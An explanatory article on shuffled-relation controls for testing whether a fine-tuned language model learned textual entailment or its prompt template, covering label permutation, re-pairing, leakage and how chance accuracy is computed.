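# Shuffled-relation controls: testing whether a fine-tuned language model learned textual entailment or its prompt template

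## Textual entailment, prompt templates and what a model can memorise

In textual entailment, also called natural language inference, someone who reads one text, the premise, would conclude that another, the hypothesis, is true. Many practical tasks depend on this relation. A question-answering system has to decide whether a passage supports an answer, and a summary should contain only what the source entails. For about two decades, researchers have used entailment questions to test how well computer systems handle meaning. More recently, they have also trained large language models on such questions, hoping to improve the models' inference.

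A model that scores well after this training may have learned something about entailment, but it may also have picked up regularities in how the researchers wrote the questions. A shuffled-relation control is an experiment designed to distinguish between these possibilities. The experimenter keeps the wording of the question but scrambles which premises, hypotheses or answers go together, which breaks the entailment relation. How to interpret the result depends on the task, the training, and what people mean when they say that a model "memorised" its prompts.

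### The relation

NIST, the US standards institute, used the standard definition in its contest, the *7th Textual Entailment Challenge @ TAC 2011* (2011): a text T entails a hypothesis H when people who read T would normally conclude that H is "most likely true". This is weaker than logical entailment, which requires H to be true in every situation where T is true, and it allows readers to use ordinary background knowledge. As a result, some borderline cases are unclear. *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) examined 40 answers that a large model had got "wrong" on a well-known entailment dataset and found some room for interpretation in every one.

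The studies closest to this question use pairs in which the premise and the hypothesis share the same two arguments and differ only in the predicate, the part of the sentence that states a relation between those arguments. *Language Models Are Poor Learners of Directional Inference* (Li, Hosseini and colleagues, 2022) gives examples. The premise "John shopped in IKEA" entails the hypothesis "John went to IKEA". It does not entail "John drove to IKEA", since he may have taken the bus. "John went to IKEA" does not entail "John shopped in IKEA", because people also go there for other reasons, such as lunch. An entailment that holds in only one direction is called directional. "Arrived at" and "got to", by contrast, entail each other.

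Directional pairs make a harder test than paraphrases. A model that has learned only that shopping and going are related will give the same answer in both orders and be wrong in one of them. Levy/Holt, a dataset that is often used in this literature, includes the reverse of each pair for this reason. The test split that Li and colleagues used has 892 directional pairs in the order that makes the entailment true and 892 in the reverse order.

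### The prompt and the training

A language model takes text as input, so the researcher has to write each pair out as a question. The fixed wording around the pair, including the answer options, is the prompt template. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Neutralizing Bias in LLM Reasoning using Entailment Graphs*, used a two-choice template for training. With the IKEA pair in its slots, the whole prompt looks like this:

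> Question: If John shopped in IKEA, then John went to IKEA. Is that true or false? (A) True; (B) false

Only the two sentences about John change from item to item. The rest of the prompt stays the same, including the lowercase "f" in the last option. The reply that the model learns to produce depends on the label. It starts with "(A) True" and states that the premise entails the hypothesis if the pair is entailing, and otherwise starts with "(B) False" and denies the entailment. This doesn't reveal the label at test time, because the model has to produce the reply itself.

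Cheng and colleagues took their pairs from entailment graphs, which are networks of predicates that a program extracts from news text and links by entailment. One rule is that if a person was assassinated in a place, the person died in that place. The researchers filled the slots with random names of the right type, producing premises such as "Steve Jobs was assassinated in London". This premise is false, but it still entails "Steve Jobs died in London". They built 5,500 positive and 5,500 negative items this way.

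Supervised fine-tuning further trains an existing model on prompts paired with correct replies. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights to make the tokens of the correct reply more probable, given the prompt and the preceding reply tokens. The usual training objective counts only the reply tokens, so the model is not directly trained to reproduce the prompt's wording.

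Changing every weight in a large model takes a lot of memory and computation. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, which needs less. This method freezes each original weight matrix W, adds the product BA of two thin matrices to it, and trains only B and A. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8, B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, and together they hold 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many. B starts at zero, so the model is unchanged when training begins. Cheng and colleagues used rank 8 and went through their training data 12 times.

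Even so small a correction leaves plenty of room for rote learning. *LoRA Without Regret*, a set of experiments from the AI company Thinking Machines, found that low-rank adaptation performed as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets. By the company's count, a rank-1 adapter covering all the weight matrices of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model has about 3 million trainable parameters. The labels of 11,000 true-or-false items, by comparison, amount to only 11,000 bits.

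### Four things called memorisation

Cheng and colleagues ran their shuffled control because they worried that the improvement might come from "simply memorizing the structure of query prompt templates". That phrase can mean several things, which affect a test score in different ways.

A model can learn the answer format, which is useful but has nothing to do with entailment. Before fine-tuning, it may answer an entailment question with a paragraph of discussion or a third option of its own, or it may not reliably match each letter to the right judgement. Training on thousands of replies that begin with "(A) True" or "(B) False" fixes these problems.

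A model can also come to depend on the template's fixed wording ("If", "then" and "Is that true or false?"). Wording does affect how models behave. In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) found in preliminary runs that GPT-3.5 performed at chance on three of the eight templates they tried, all of which put the inference in a negated, back-to-front form. A model fine-tuned on a single template might well do worse on another. That would be a failure to generalise across wordings, which is different from getting answers right because of the wording.

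A model might also memorise individual training items, such as the fact that the answer to the Steve Jobs question was "(A) True". This raises its score on the training data, but helps on a test only if the test items are the same as training items or very close to them. Li and colleagues therefore moved a pair and its reverse into the same split whenever the original division had separated them. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (November 2026) reports memorisation rates between 0.015% and 4.6% of sequences, depending on the dataset. Those figures come from one small model and from general text such as web pages and emails, so they are a poor guide to how many entailment items a model retains after 12 passes.

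Finally, the model retains facts from pretraining, the much larger round of training on general text before fine-tuning. Asked whether "George Bush resided in Texas" entails "George Bush is a politician from Texas", it may answer "true" regardless of the premise because the second statement appeared in its pretraining text. McKenna and colleagues call this attestation bias. Using random names, as in the Steve Jobs example, can make such knowledge useless during fine-tuning.

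Researchers studying factual recall have also had to separate stored facts from regularities in the training data. *Factual Probing Is [MASK]* (2021) describes fine-tuning a copy of the language model BERT whose parameters had been set to random values. This copy has no pretrained knowledge, so whatever it gets right must come from patterns in the fine-tuning data. Pretraining text may also contain the test questions themselves. Madaan and colleagues trained two models from scratch, searched the pretraining text for eight-token sequences from the test items, and found virtually no inflation of the scores on entailment benchmarks.

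### Why a constant template cannot predict the label

Suppose that a model has learned the fixed wording perfectly and nothing else. Every question contains the same wording, so the model has the same grounds for its answer every time. Let q be the probability that it answers "true", and let p be the share of test items for which "true" is correct. Its expected accuracy is

qp + (1 − q)(1 − p).

On a balanced test, p is one half, and the expression equals one half for every value of q. A model scores 50% whether it always answers "true", answers "true" at random nine times in ten, or picks each answer by coin toss. Further training on the template will not change this score.

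*Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta, 2021) measures how much a given type of model can learn about the label from the input by fine-tuning two copies, one on the real inputs and one on an empty string. The second copy can learn only how common each label is. The usable information is the extra certainty about the label, in bits, that the real inputs provide. If input and label are statistically independent, the usable information is zero and accuracy cannot exceed the share of the most common label. A template with empty slots is equivalent to an empty string for this purpose because it is the same for every item.

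If "memorising the template" means memorising its fixed wording, arithmetic is enough to show that this alone cannot raise the score on a balanced test, so no shuffled control is needed to rule it out. Template learning can raise a score only if at least one of four further conditions holds.

**The template varies with the label.** A researcher might assemble 1,000 questions, half of them true entailments, from two sources with slightly different phrasing. Of the 500 true items, 350 use "If X, then Y" and 150 use "X, so Y". The proportions are reversed among the 500 false items. A model that answers "true" to "If X, then Y" and "false" to "X, so Y" would get 700 right, whatever X and Y are. Researchers can prevent this by using the same wording for both labels, as Cheng and colleagues did in their training questions.

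**The classes are unbalanced.** *Entailment Graph Learning with Textual Entailment and Soft Transitivity* (2022) reports that the complete Levy/Holt dataset has 18,407 items, of which 3,916 are positive and 14,491 negative. A model that has learned only which answer is more common, and so always answers "false", is right on 78.7% of them. It is right on 50% of the directional test split, which has 892 items of each kind. Researchers can also create imbalance by merging labels. Many datasets distinguish entailment, contradiction and neutral, and experimenters often merge the last two into "not entailed". If the three labels were equally common before the merge, "false" is correct two times in three afterwards.

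**The base model was losing marks for badly formed answers.** On a balanced test of 1,000 questions, a base model might judge entailment correctly 70% of the time but give unreadable answers to 200 questions, which are marked wrong. It would get 70% of the remaining 800 right, which is 560, or 56% of the test. Fine-tuning that taught it only the answer format would raise its score to 70%. This 14-point format gain is a real improvement, but the model understands entailment no better than before. If the base model had been guessing, the same training would have raised its score from 40% to only 50%, which is chance level. Learning the format can take a model above chance only if it could already judge entailment to some degree.

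Something like this happens in practice. On directional Levy/Holt questions, McKenna and colleagues measured the area under the precision-recall curve, where they put random performance at 50%. LLaMA scored 56.6% without examples and 65.0% with four worked examples in the prompt. PaLM rose from 61.5% to 80.2%. Four examples are very few for learning what entailment is, so most of the improvement probably came from the models learning what kind of answer was expected. However, the examples included explanations, which may have taught a little more than format. Unreadable answers also account for only part of the improvement. Madaan and colleagues compared the probabilities of the answer letters directly, so no answer could be malformed, and most of their tests still showed poor accuracy without examples and a sharp rise after just one.

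In the study by Cheng and colleagues, fine-tuning had less room to improve scores by teaching the answer format. The original models, which served as the baseline, were given four worked examples before each question and could already roughly follow the format. Every model answered A or B on every development question.

People sometimes use "template" loosely to mean the template together with the words that usually fill its slots. Suppose "went to" is the hypothesis predicate in 200 of 1,000 balanced questions, and 160 of those 200 are true entailments. Of the other 800 questions, 340 are true and 460 are false. A model that answers "true" when it sees "went to" and "false" otherwise gets 160 plus 460 right, or 62%, without ever comparing a hypothesis with its premise.

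Real fillers have regularities of this kind, some of them subtler. Cheng, Wang and Steedman (2025), in *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference*, measured how common the predicates are in an entailment-graph training set. In the true entailments, the average frequency on their scale was 36 for premises and 209 for hypotheses. In the false ones, it was 109 for premises and 33 for hypotheses. Answering "true" whenever the hypothesis has the more common predicate would be a good rule on such data. This rule depends on what fills the slots, so the constant-template argument does not apply to it. The rule is also partly related to meaning, because general words tend to be more common than specific ones, and specific statements tend to entail general ones. For example, whispering to someone entails talking to them.

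### The shuffled-relation control

A shuffled-relation control keeps the template but breaks the link between premise, hypothesis and label. Researchers can shuffle the training data, fine-tune a second copy of the model on it (the control model), and test that copy on intact questions. Alternatively, they can train the model normally and shuffle the test data. Papers rarely use a common name for either form. Cheng and colleagues write of "randomly shuffled" entailment graphs for their training-side version, while McKenna and colleagues call their test-side version the Random Premise Task. Other names for the idea include shuffled pairings, permuted labels and counterfactual shuffles. Work on probing, which trains small classifiers on a model's internal states, uses a closely related method called a control task, in which words receive random labels.

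## How relations are shuffled while the prompt stays the same

An experimenter who wants to break the link between premise and hypothesis can move the labels, move whole premises from item to item, or change only the premise's predicate. All three leave the prompt template alone. They differ in what else they remove, and that determines how to read the result. (Shuffling the words inside a sentence is another matter, since it damages the sentences themselves.)

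The arguments in the four example items below have types. Two items are about a person and a place, and two are about a medicine and a disease. The medicine names are invented. Each item would go into the same prompt, such as "If Ana was assassinated in Lima, then Ana died in Lima. Is that true or false?"

| Item | Premise | Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana was assassinated in Lima | Ana died in Lima | true |
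| 2 | Ben gave a speech in Oslo | Ben was born in Oslo | false |
| 3 | Veltrin cures gout | Veltrin is effective against gout | true |
| 4 | Norapil was tested against malaria | Norapil prevents malaria | false |

### Label permutation

In a label permutation, every premise keeps its hypothesis and only the labels move between items. Suppose items 1 and 4 exchange labels. According to the new labels, Ana's assassination in Lima does not entail her death there, but testing Norapil against malaria entails that it prevents the disease. Items 2 and 3 still have the correct labels.

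This may look like a half-finished shuffle, but it is what a random one normally produces. There are six ways to distribute two "true" and two "false" labels over four items. One is the original, one gets every item wrong, and the other four get exactly half of them right. In general, if a share p of the labels is "true", the share that remains correct after a random permutation is on average

p² + (1 − p)².

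Randomly permuting the labels would leave, on average, half of them unchanged in a balanced set and 66.5% unchanged in the full Levy/Holt dataset, where 21.3% of the labels are positive. The permuted labels would still contain no information about entailment, because an entailing pair would be no more likely than any other pair to be labeled "true".

Requiring every label to change would be a mistake. With only two possible labels, this would reverse all of them, and a model that had learned entailment could fit the shuffled dataset perfectly by always giving the opposite answer.

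### Re-pairing and predicate replacement

Re-pairing gives each hypothesis a premise from another item. The experimenter can keep each hypothesis's original label or relabel all the new pairs "false", since few of the new premises will entail their hypotheses.

Predicate replacement changes the premise's predicate but keeps its arguments. McKenna and colleagues did this in their Random Premise Task and relabelled every item as not entailed. In the table below, each hypothesis keeps its label after re-pairing, and every label is "false" after predicate replacement.

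| Hypothesis (unchanged) | Premise after re-pairing | Label | Premise after predicate replacement | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana died in Lima | Ben gave a speech in Oslo | true | Ana gave a speech in Lima | false |
| Ben was born in Oslo | Ana was assassinated in Lima | false | Ben was assassinated in Oslo | false |
| Veltrin is effective against gout | Norapil was tested against malaria | true | Veltrin was tested against gout | false |
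| Norapil prevents malaria | Veltrin cures gout | false | Norapil cures malaria | false |

The three operations compare as follows.

| Property | Label permutation | Re-pairing (labels stay with hypotheses) | Predicate replacement (all relabelled "false") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt template | preserved | preserved | preserved |
| Label frequencies | preserved | preserved | destroyed |
| Word frequencies | preserved | preserved | preserved for hypotheses and arguments, roughly preserved for premise predicates |
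| Association between hypothesis and label | destroyed | preserved | destroyed, since the label never varies |
| Word overlap between the two sentences | preserved | mostly destroyed | preserved for the arguments |
| Entailment between the two sentences | preserved, but the labels no longer follow it | destroyed | destroyed, and the labels say so |

The fourth row matters most for interpreting a control. The earlier rule scored 62% on 1,000 balanced questions by answering "true" to the 200 with "went to" in the hypothesis and "false" to the rest. It still scores 62% after re-pairing if the labels stay with the hypotheses, because it never uses the premise. After a label permutation, about half of the 200 "went to" questions are labeled "true", as are about half of the other 800, so the rule gets about 100 plus 400 right, or 50%. The label permutation removes both the cue in the hypothesis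 and the relation between the sentences, so an experimenter who runs only this control can't separate their effects.

A model can also reject an entailment from word overlap alone. Given "Ben gave a speech in Oslo" and "Ana died in Lima", it can answer "false" because the names differ, without knowing what either predicate means. Predicate replacement prevents this by keeping Ana and Lima in both sentences. The labels are also correct after predicate replacement (last row of the table), except when a replacement happens to produce a real entailment, so a model that understands entailment should answer "false" almost every time and score close to 100%.

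### What a cue on one side can do

Levy, Remus and colleagues (2015), in *Do Supervised Distributional Methods Really Learn Lexical Inference Relations?*, ran an early re-pairing control on single words. They studied classifiers trained to decide whether one word entails another, as "cat" entails "animal". The classifiers received a vector for each word that summarised the contexts in which it tends to appear. The researchers took the true pairs from the test set, combined every first word with every second word, and removed the combinations already in the list of true pairs. This left mismatches such as (banana, animal).

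The classifiers accepted mismatched pairs almost as often as true pairs, with the fitted line across all datasets and settings putting the acceptance rate for mismatched pairs at 0.935 times the rate for true pairs. Classifiers given only the second word came within five points of the best method on four of the five datasets. Levy and colleagues concluded that the classifiers had learned which words are likely to be categories, and that their decisions depended little on whether the category fitted the word it was paired with.

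They also found a mathematical reason. A linear support vector machine, one of the classifiers they used, judges a new pair (x, y) by its similarity to training pairs (xₛ, yₛ). If the input is the two vectors joined end to end, that similarity is

x · xₛ + y · yₛ.

The first term compares the two first words and the second compares the two second words, but no term compares x with y. If the training data include (apple, fruit) and (cat, animal), then both words in (banana, animal) resemble training words in the same positions. Classifiers that did compare x with y lowered the ratio from 0.935 to 0.618, although they performed only slightly better overall.

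A language model reads the premise and hypothesis together, so it can compare them. But it may not compare them if the hypothesis alone predicts the label well enough.

### Types and categories

Choosing a replacement predicate at random could produce "Ana cures Lima", which a model might reject as nonsense whether or not it had learned entailment. Experimenters therefore use type constraints, which require the new predicate to accept the same kinds of arguments as the old one.

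McKenna and colleagues applied the constraint automatically, using a program that linked each name to an entry in Freebase, a large database of people, places and things, and looked up which of 48 types it belonged to. They then drew a new predicate at random from other premises whose slots had the same types, and put the original names into the matching slots. For example, "[medicine] is indicated for patients with [disease]" might become "[medicine] does not cure [disease]". Types also help to keep a word's meaning fixed, since the type of the second argument distinguishes running an organisation from running software.

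When the program couldn't identify a name, it assigned the default type "thing", which rules out very little. Types also don't determine the order of the arguments when both have the same type. For example, when "was hired by" replaces "taught" in the premise "Ana taught Ben", the types don't show who hired whom.

A shuffle can exchange material only among items of the same kind (a within-category shuffle) or among any items (an across-category shuffle). In the re-pairing table above, "Ana died in Lima" received a premise about another person in another city, which is a within-category shuffle. An across-category shuffle might pair it with the premise "Veltrin cures gout".

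Researchers have used both kinds of shuffle outside entailment. In *Cross-Modal Taxonomic Generalization in (Vision-) Language Models*, Xu, Sandoval-Castañeda and colleagues (2026) attached the label "crow" to pictures of penguins in a within-category shuffle and to pictures of kayaks in an across-category one. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) shuffled only within one domain and one level of a hierarchy, so a city might be paired with the wrong country but never with a continent.

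Across-category mismatches are much easier to detect. Suppose a model answers "true" to 80% of intact entailing pairs, 75% of within-category mismatches and 5% of across-category mismatches. Someone who ran only the across-category test would probably conclude that the model was sensitive to entailment. The within-category result shows that the model's answers depended mostly on whether the two sentences were about the same sort of thing.

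*Take and Took, Gaggle and Goose, Book and Read* (2015) reports a case of this error with word pairs. A classifier trained to recognise verbs and their past tenses accepted (turn, took), which pairs a verb with the past tense of a different verb. The researchers then retrained their classifiers with two kinds of false pair. In "shuffled pairs", the second word came from another pair with the same relation, and in "opposite pairs", the two words were reversed. For the whole-part relation, precision (the share of accepted pairs that were correct) rose from 0.13 to 0.95, while recall (the share of correct pairs that were accepted) fell from 0.96 to 0.84. The researchers added both kinds of false pair together, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the shuffling.

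### Items that stay where they were

In a random permutation of n items, each item has a 1 in n chance of staying in its original place, so the expected number of items that stay, called fixed points, is one for any n. In a re-paired dataset, a fixed point is an item that keeps its original pairing even though the experimenter believes it was shuffled.

One intact item among thousands makes no difference. A within-category shuffle leaves more items intact because each category is permuted separately, and each permutation leaves one item in place on average. If 1,000 items fall into 100 categories of ten, about 100 items, or 10% of the dataset, will stay in place. With categories of two, half of the items will. An item that is alone in its category can't move.

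Xu and colleagues write that no concept maps to itself in their within-category shuffle, but the algorithm printed in their appendix shuffles at random without checking for this. It also groups concepts by the exact set of categories they belong to, so any concept with a unique set would keep its own pictures. The check may be missing only from the printed version.

Re-pairing requires a permutation with no fixed points, called a derangement. About 37% of random permutations qualify, so the experimenter can redraw until one does, which takes fewer than three attempts on average. Alternatively, the experimenter can put the items in random order and give each hypothesis the next item's premise, with the last hypothesis getting the first premise. If the dataset contains repeated premises, the check for unchanged pairs has to compare the text of the premises, because a hypothesis could otherwise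 receive an identical premise from a different row.

The same rule suits labels that have many possible values, such as the countries in the study by Sakata and colleagues. They gave every concept a parent other than its own and kept the number of times each parent appeared the same "whenever feasible". This isn't always possible. If six of ten cities are in Japan, only four labels name another country, so at least two Japanese cities must keep the right answer. The experimenter must either accept those correct labels or change the label frequencies. As explained above, true-or-false labels shouldn't follow this rule.

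### Entailments that return by accident

A random premise sometimes entails the hypothesis. For example, the hypothesis "Ana died in Lima" might be paired with the premise "Ana was executed in Lima". When McKenna and colleagues inspected their random premises by hand, they found that 9.6% were real entailments and were undecided about another 3.8%, so even a perfect reader would have appeared to fail on about a tenth of the items.

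These accidental entailments are more common with general hypotheses. "Ben went to Oslo" follows from "Ben drove to Oslo", "Ben shopped in Oslo" and many other premises, while very few premises entail "Ben was assassinated in Oslo". General hypotheses are also more likely to have the label "true" in the original data, so if labels stay with their hypotheses after re-pairing, the accidental entailments will tend to have the correct label. A control model trained on this data could still learn a little about entailment from them.

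Near-synonyms are the clearest case. Replacing "was assassinated in" with "was murdered in" changes the premise but leaves the entailment intact. Relations on the same topic cause a milder problem. "Ana was shot in Lima" does not strictly entail that she died there, but some readers would consider it likely, which may be enough under the standard definition. In the table above, "Norapil cures malaria" does not entail "Norapil prevents malaria", but a careless reader might say that it does.

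An experimenter can discard replacements that are too similar in meaning to the original predicate, but discarding too many turns a within-category shuffle into an across-category one. The risk is greatest in a test that mixes intact true pairs with re-paired false ones, because if all the false pairs combine unrelated topics, a model can score perfectly by checking whether the topics match.

### Leaks between training and test

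Experimenters should divide the data into training and test sets before they shuffle. If they shuffle the pooled data first, a hypothesis from the test set can end up in the training set with its label attached. Suppose this happens to 200 of the 1,000 hypotheses in a balanced test set. A control model that has memorised those 200 and guesses on the rest will get about 200 + 400 = 600 right, or 60%. An experimenter unaware of the leak might think the model had learned something about entailment from the shuffled data.

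Words shared between training and test data can mislead a classifier even when no complete item appears in both. *Nine Features in a Random Forest to Learn Taxonomical Semantic Relations* (2016) tests a classifier for category relations on 3,200 true pairs and 3,200 switched ones, such as (apple, animal) and (dog, fruit). The classifier wrongly accepted up to 100% of the switched pairs when their words had appeared in true pairs during training. Adding another 3,200 switched pairs to the data, labelled as unrelated, lowered the overall score from 90.7% to 84%. The classifier then mistook only 576 of 6,400 unrelated pairs (9%) for category relations.

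The strictest protection is to divide the vocabulary between training and testing. Levy and colleagues assigned every word to one or the other and dropped the pairs that contained a word from each, which removed about half of each dataset. This still did not remove every one-sided cue. The high acceptance rate for mismatches came from data divided in this way, so the classifiers must have been recognising unfamiliar words as likely categories. For sentence pairs, an experimenter could divide the predicates instead.

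### When shuffled labels teach something else

A shuffled control assumes that a model can learn nothing useful from scrambled labels. Saglam, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Task Representations from In-Context Learning*, argue that this assumption fails for numerical regression. They studied in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt without changing its weights. To test whether a particular combination of the model's internal activations, called a task vector, encodes the task, they made the examples useless, added the vector, and checked whether the model could perform the task again.

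For language tasks, shuffling the answers makes the examples useless. Suppose a prompt contains the examples "vanish → appear" and "short → tall", and the model has to give the opposite of "increase". After shuffling, the examples read "vanish → tall" and "short → appear". They no longer indicate that the task is to find opposites, but shuffling doesn't change what the model has already learned about the words' meanings.

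In the regression task, the examples are inputs x with outputs y = w · x, and the model has to work out the coefficients w. Saglam and colleagues used models pre-trained on such linear functions. Pre-training already builds in a linear relationship, so these models use the examples only to find w. Shuffled outputs conflict with that relationship and therefore mislead the model, when shuffling should only have removed information.

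A small example shows the problem. Let the rule be y = 3x, with inputs 1, 2 and 4 and outputs 3, 6 and 12. Shuffle the outputs so that they read 6, 12 and 3. The best-fitting line through the origin now has the slope

(1×6 + 2×12 + 4×3) / (1² + 2² + 4²) = 42/21 = 2.

A model that fits this line would answer 10 for x = 5, but the right answer is 15. It makes this error because it learned a wrong rule from the shuffled examples, so it can't serve as a baseline for a model that has learned no rule.

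Saglam and colleagues trained their regression models on prompts up to a certain length and tested them on longer ones. The models had never learned to use the later positions, so the longer prompts disrupted in-context learning without containing false examples.

The objection is weaker for a large entailment dataset, where thousands of shuffled true-or-false labels are unlikely to follow any simple rule. It applies fully to a prompt with only a handful of examples. When items 1 and 4 exchanged labels earlier, both items about people became "false" and both items about medicines became "true". Two of the six possible arrangements split the labels by type this way. A model shown those four examples could reasonably infer that the task was to recognise medicines.

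### A checklist for building and auditing a shuffled set

1. Divide the data into training and test sets first, keeping a pair and its reverse together. Shuffle each set separately, and search for hypotheses and predicates that appear in both.
2. Decide whether cues in the hypothesis should survive. If they should, re-pair the premises and leave the labels with the hypotheses. If they shouldn't, permute the labels. Running both shows how much the hypothesis contributes.
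3. Record the types of the arguments and how many names received a default type. Check the order of the arguments when both have the same type.
4. Shuffle within categories, and add an across-category version if it is important to know how far the model relies on topic.
5. For re-pairing, use a permutation with no fixed points and compare the old and new sentences as text. For true-or-false labels, use an ordinary random permutation, and check that about p² + (1 − p)² of them are still correct.
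6. Compare the original and shuffled sets on label frequencies, word frequencies, word overlap and the share of "true" labels for each common hypothesis predicate. Any difference should be one that the experimenter intended.
7. Read a random sample by hand, with some intact items mixed in so that the reader can't assume every pair is unrelated. In a sample of 200, a 10% rate of accidental entailment has a margin of error of about four percentage points. If every item in a test has the label "false", a cheaper option is to read only the items that the model called "true", as the researchers did for random word pairs in *Take and Took, Gaggle and Goose, Book and Read*. This corrects the model's error count but doesn't show how many accidental entailments the whole set contains.
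8. Repeat the shuffle with several random seeds and report the spread. Sakata and colleagues averaged over five.

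## Training and testing on shuffled relations, and how chance is measured

In one common version of the control, the experimenter shuffles the labels in the training set and, separately, in the test set, then trains a control model on the shuffled training set and tests it against the shuffled test labels. The control model nearly always scores at chance. It would do so whatever the original model had learned, so its score is not evidence that the original model learned a real relation, although researchers have interpreted it that way.

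### Why the score has to fall to chance

Suppose the control model has already answered every test item, so its answers are fixed. Permuting the test labels gives each item a particular label with a probability equal to that label's share of the test set. Call this share pₖ for label k, and let rₖ be the share of items to which the model gave answer k. The expected accuracy is the sum over all labels of

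pₖ × rₖ.

This calculation holds whether the answers come from a large language model, a coin toss, or a person who understands every sentence perfectly. It requires only that the test labels be shuffled independently of anything the model saw.

As with the constant template, the expected accuracy on a balanced true-or-false test is always 50%. If 70% of the labels are "false" and 30% are "true", the expected accuracy depends on how often the model gives each answer.

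| How the model answers | Calculation | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Always "false" | 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 | 70% |
| "False" 70% of the time | 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 | 58% |
| "False" half of the time | 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 | 50% |
| Always "true" | 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 | 30% |

An unbalanced test therefore has no single chance level. A control model that learns nothing else will tend to give the most common answer, so its score may approach 70%. An experimenter who expected 50% might wrongly conclude that some information had survived the shuffle. Someone who answered all the original questions correctly would score 58%, because their answers would have the same frequencies as the labels.

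Unreadable replies lower the accuracy expected by chance because they match no label. If a tenth of the replies on a balanced two-label test are unreadable, the expected accuracy is 45%.

### What a fall to chance rules out

Since every learner should score at chance, a higher score means something is wrong with the experiment. The scoring program may have a bug. The template used by Cheng and colleagues contains both "(A) True" and "(B) false", so a program that mistakenly searched the prompt as well as the reply would always find the correct option and report 100%, even on shuffled labels. The control would also reveal a bug that copied test items into the training set along with their shuffled labels.

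Other leaks disappear when the labels are shuffled. If the same premise and hypothesis appear in both the training set and the test set, the original model can memorize the answer, which raises its score. Shuffling each set's labels separately gives the two copies unrelated labels, so memorizing one doesn't help with the other. The control model then scores at chance even though the original result is inflated.

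Cues in the wording can disappear in the same way. In the earlier example with questions from two sources, a model could get 70% from the phrasing alone. If each question keeps its wording while the labels move, the control model gets 50%. If a program chooses the wording after the shuffle, based on the new label, the control model can still get 70%, so the experimenter will notice the problem. It is therefore best to shuffle the labels right after dividing the data, before building any prompts.

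A fall to chance can rule out scoring errors and some kinds of leakage, but it can't show that the original model learned entailment, because the control result would be the same if that model had relied entirely on a cue in the hypothesis.

### Re-pairing can expose a one-sided cue

Re-pairing premises with hypotheses in both the training and test sets, while keeping each label with its hypothesis, is more informative because cues in the hypothesis can still predict the label. A model then gets the highest possible accuracy by choosing the more common label for each kind of hypothesis.

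The earlier "went to" rule, for instance, still scores 62% after re-pairing but only 50% after label permutation. A control model that learns this rule from re-paired training data will therefore score about 62% on re-paired test data, which shows that the hypotheses alone partly predict the labels.

Suppose the original model scores 75% on the intact test, which is 25 points above chance. The hypothesis cue could explain up to 12 of those points, but it may explain fewer, since the model could have answered some of those questions by comparing the sentences. The other 13 points probably depend on the premise, but the model could have gained them by noticing shared words or a shared topic.

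A re-paired control isn't guaranteed to score at chance, so it is also informative when it does. Such a score suggests the hypotheses contain no strong cue, provided the control model had enough training data to find one. To look for a cue in the premises, the experimenter can keep each label with its premise and shuffle the hypotheses.

### A permuted-label control on BERT

In *Relational Schemata in BERT Are Inducible, Not Emergent*, Gawin (2025) used a label permutation to support a claim about relations between concepts. The task was to classify how two concepts are related, not to judge entailment, but the control works the same way.

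Gawin selected 400 concept pairs for each of nine relations in ConceptNet, a large database of everyday knowledge, for a total of 3,600 pairs, and grouped the relations into three classes. The taxonomic class covered "is a", "defined as" and "distinct from". The mereological class, which concerns parts and wholes, covered "part of", "has a" and "made of". The functional class covered "used for", "causes" and "capable of". Every input had the two concepts on either side of BERT's separator token. Gawin trained on 70% of the pairs and tested on the remaining 1,080.

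A simple classifier trained on the internal representations of an unmodified BERT was 79% accurate. Fine-tuning BERT on the task raised accuracy to 90%. Gawin also measured whether pairs from the same class had similar representations. The correlation rose from 0.04 before fine-tuning to 0.77 afterwards, so the paper describes the relational structure as induced by training.

As a control, Gawin randomly permuted the class labels across the concept pairs. Accuracy was close to one third, with errors spread roughly evenly over the classes. Gawin wrote that high accuracy in the control would have suggested that the classifier was exploiting artefacts in the dataset, and concluded that the main results "are not artifacts of embedding geometry, label bias, or data leakage".

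The calculation above doesn't support this reading. With three equally common classes, every pₖ is one third, so the expected accuracy is one third whatever the classifier predicts. A classifier that relied entirely on an artefact would drop to the same accuracy as one that understood the relations.

The second concept alone could be such an artefact. Functional pairs such as (stove, cooking) often end in an activity, while taxonomic pairs such as (dog, animal) often end in a broad category, so a classifier might recognise these types without using the first concept. Gawin kept the test pairs separate from the training pairs, but a single concept such as "animal" could still appear in both sets. The classifier on unchanged BERT did best on functional pairs, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.84, against 0.77 for mereological and 0.75 for taxonomic pairs. This pattern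 is consistent with a cue in the second concept, although functional relations may just be easier to recognise.

The control adds little on the other two points. Label bias couldn't have raised the main result, because always giving the same answer scores one third on balanced classes. Duplicate pairs could have raised it, but the control wouldn't necessarily have revealed them.

The 79% is still good evidence that BERT's representations contain information about the class, since it is far above one third on pairs that the classifier hadn't seen. But it is unclear how much of this information concerns the relation and how much concerns the individual concepts. Re-pairing the concepts could help separate the two. If Gawin had kept each label with its second concept, replaced the first concept and still obtained 70%, most of the original result could have come from the second concept alone.

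### Why training accuracy can stay high

A control model that scores at chance on held-out items may do very well on its training items. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed this for image classifiers in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They trained standard neural networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, after replacing the labels with random ones.

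One network with about 1.65 million parameters, trained on random labels, scored 100% on the training images and 9.78% on the test images, where guessing would give 10%. Trained on the true labels with the same settings, it again scored 100% on the training images, but 85.75% on the test images. Training accuracy was therefore the same whether the network had learned something general or had only memorised.

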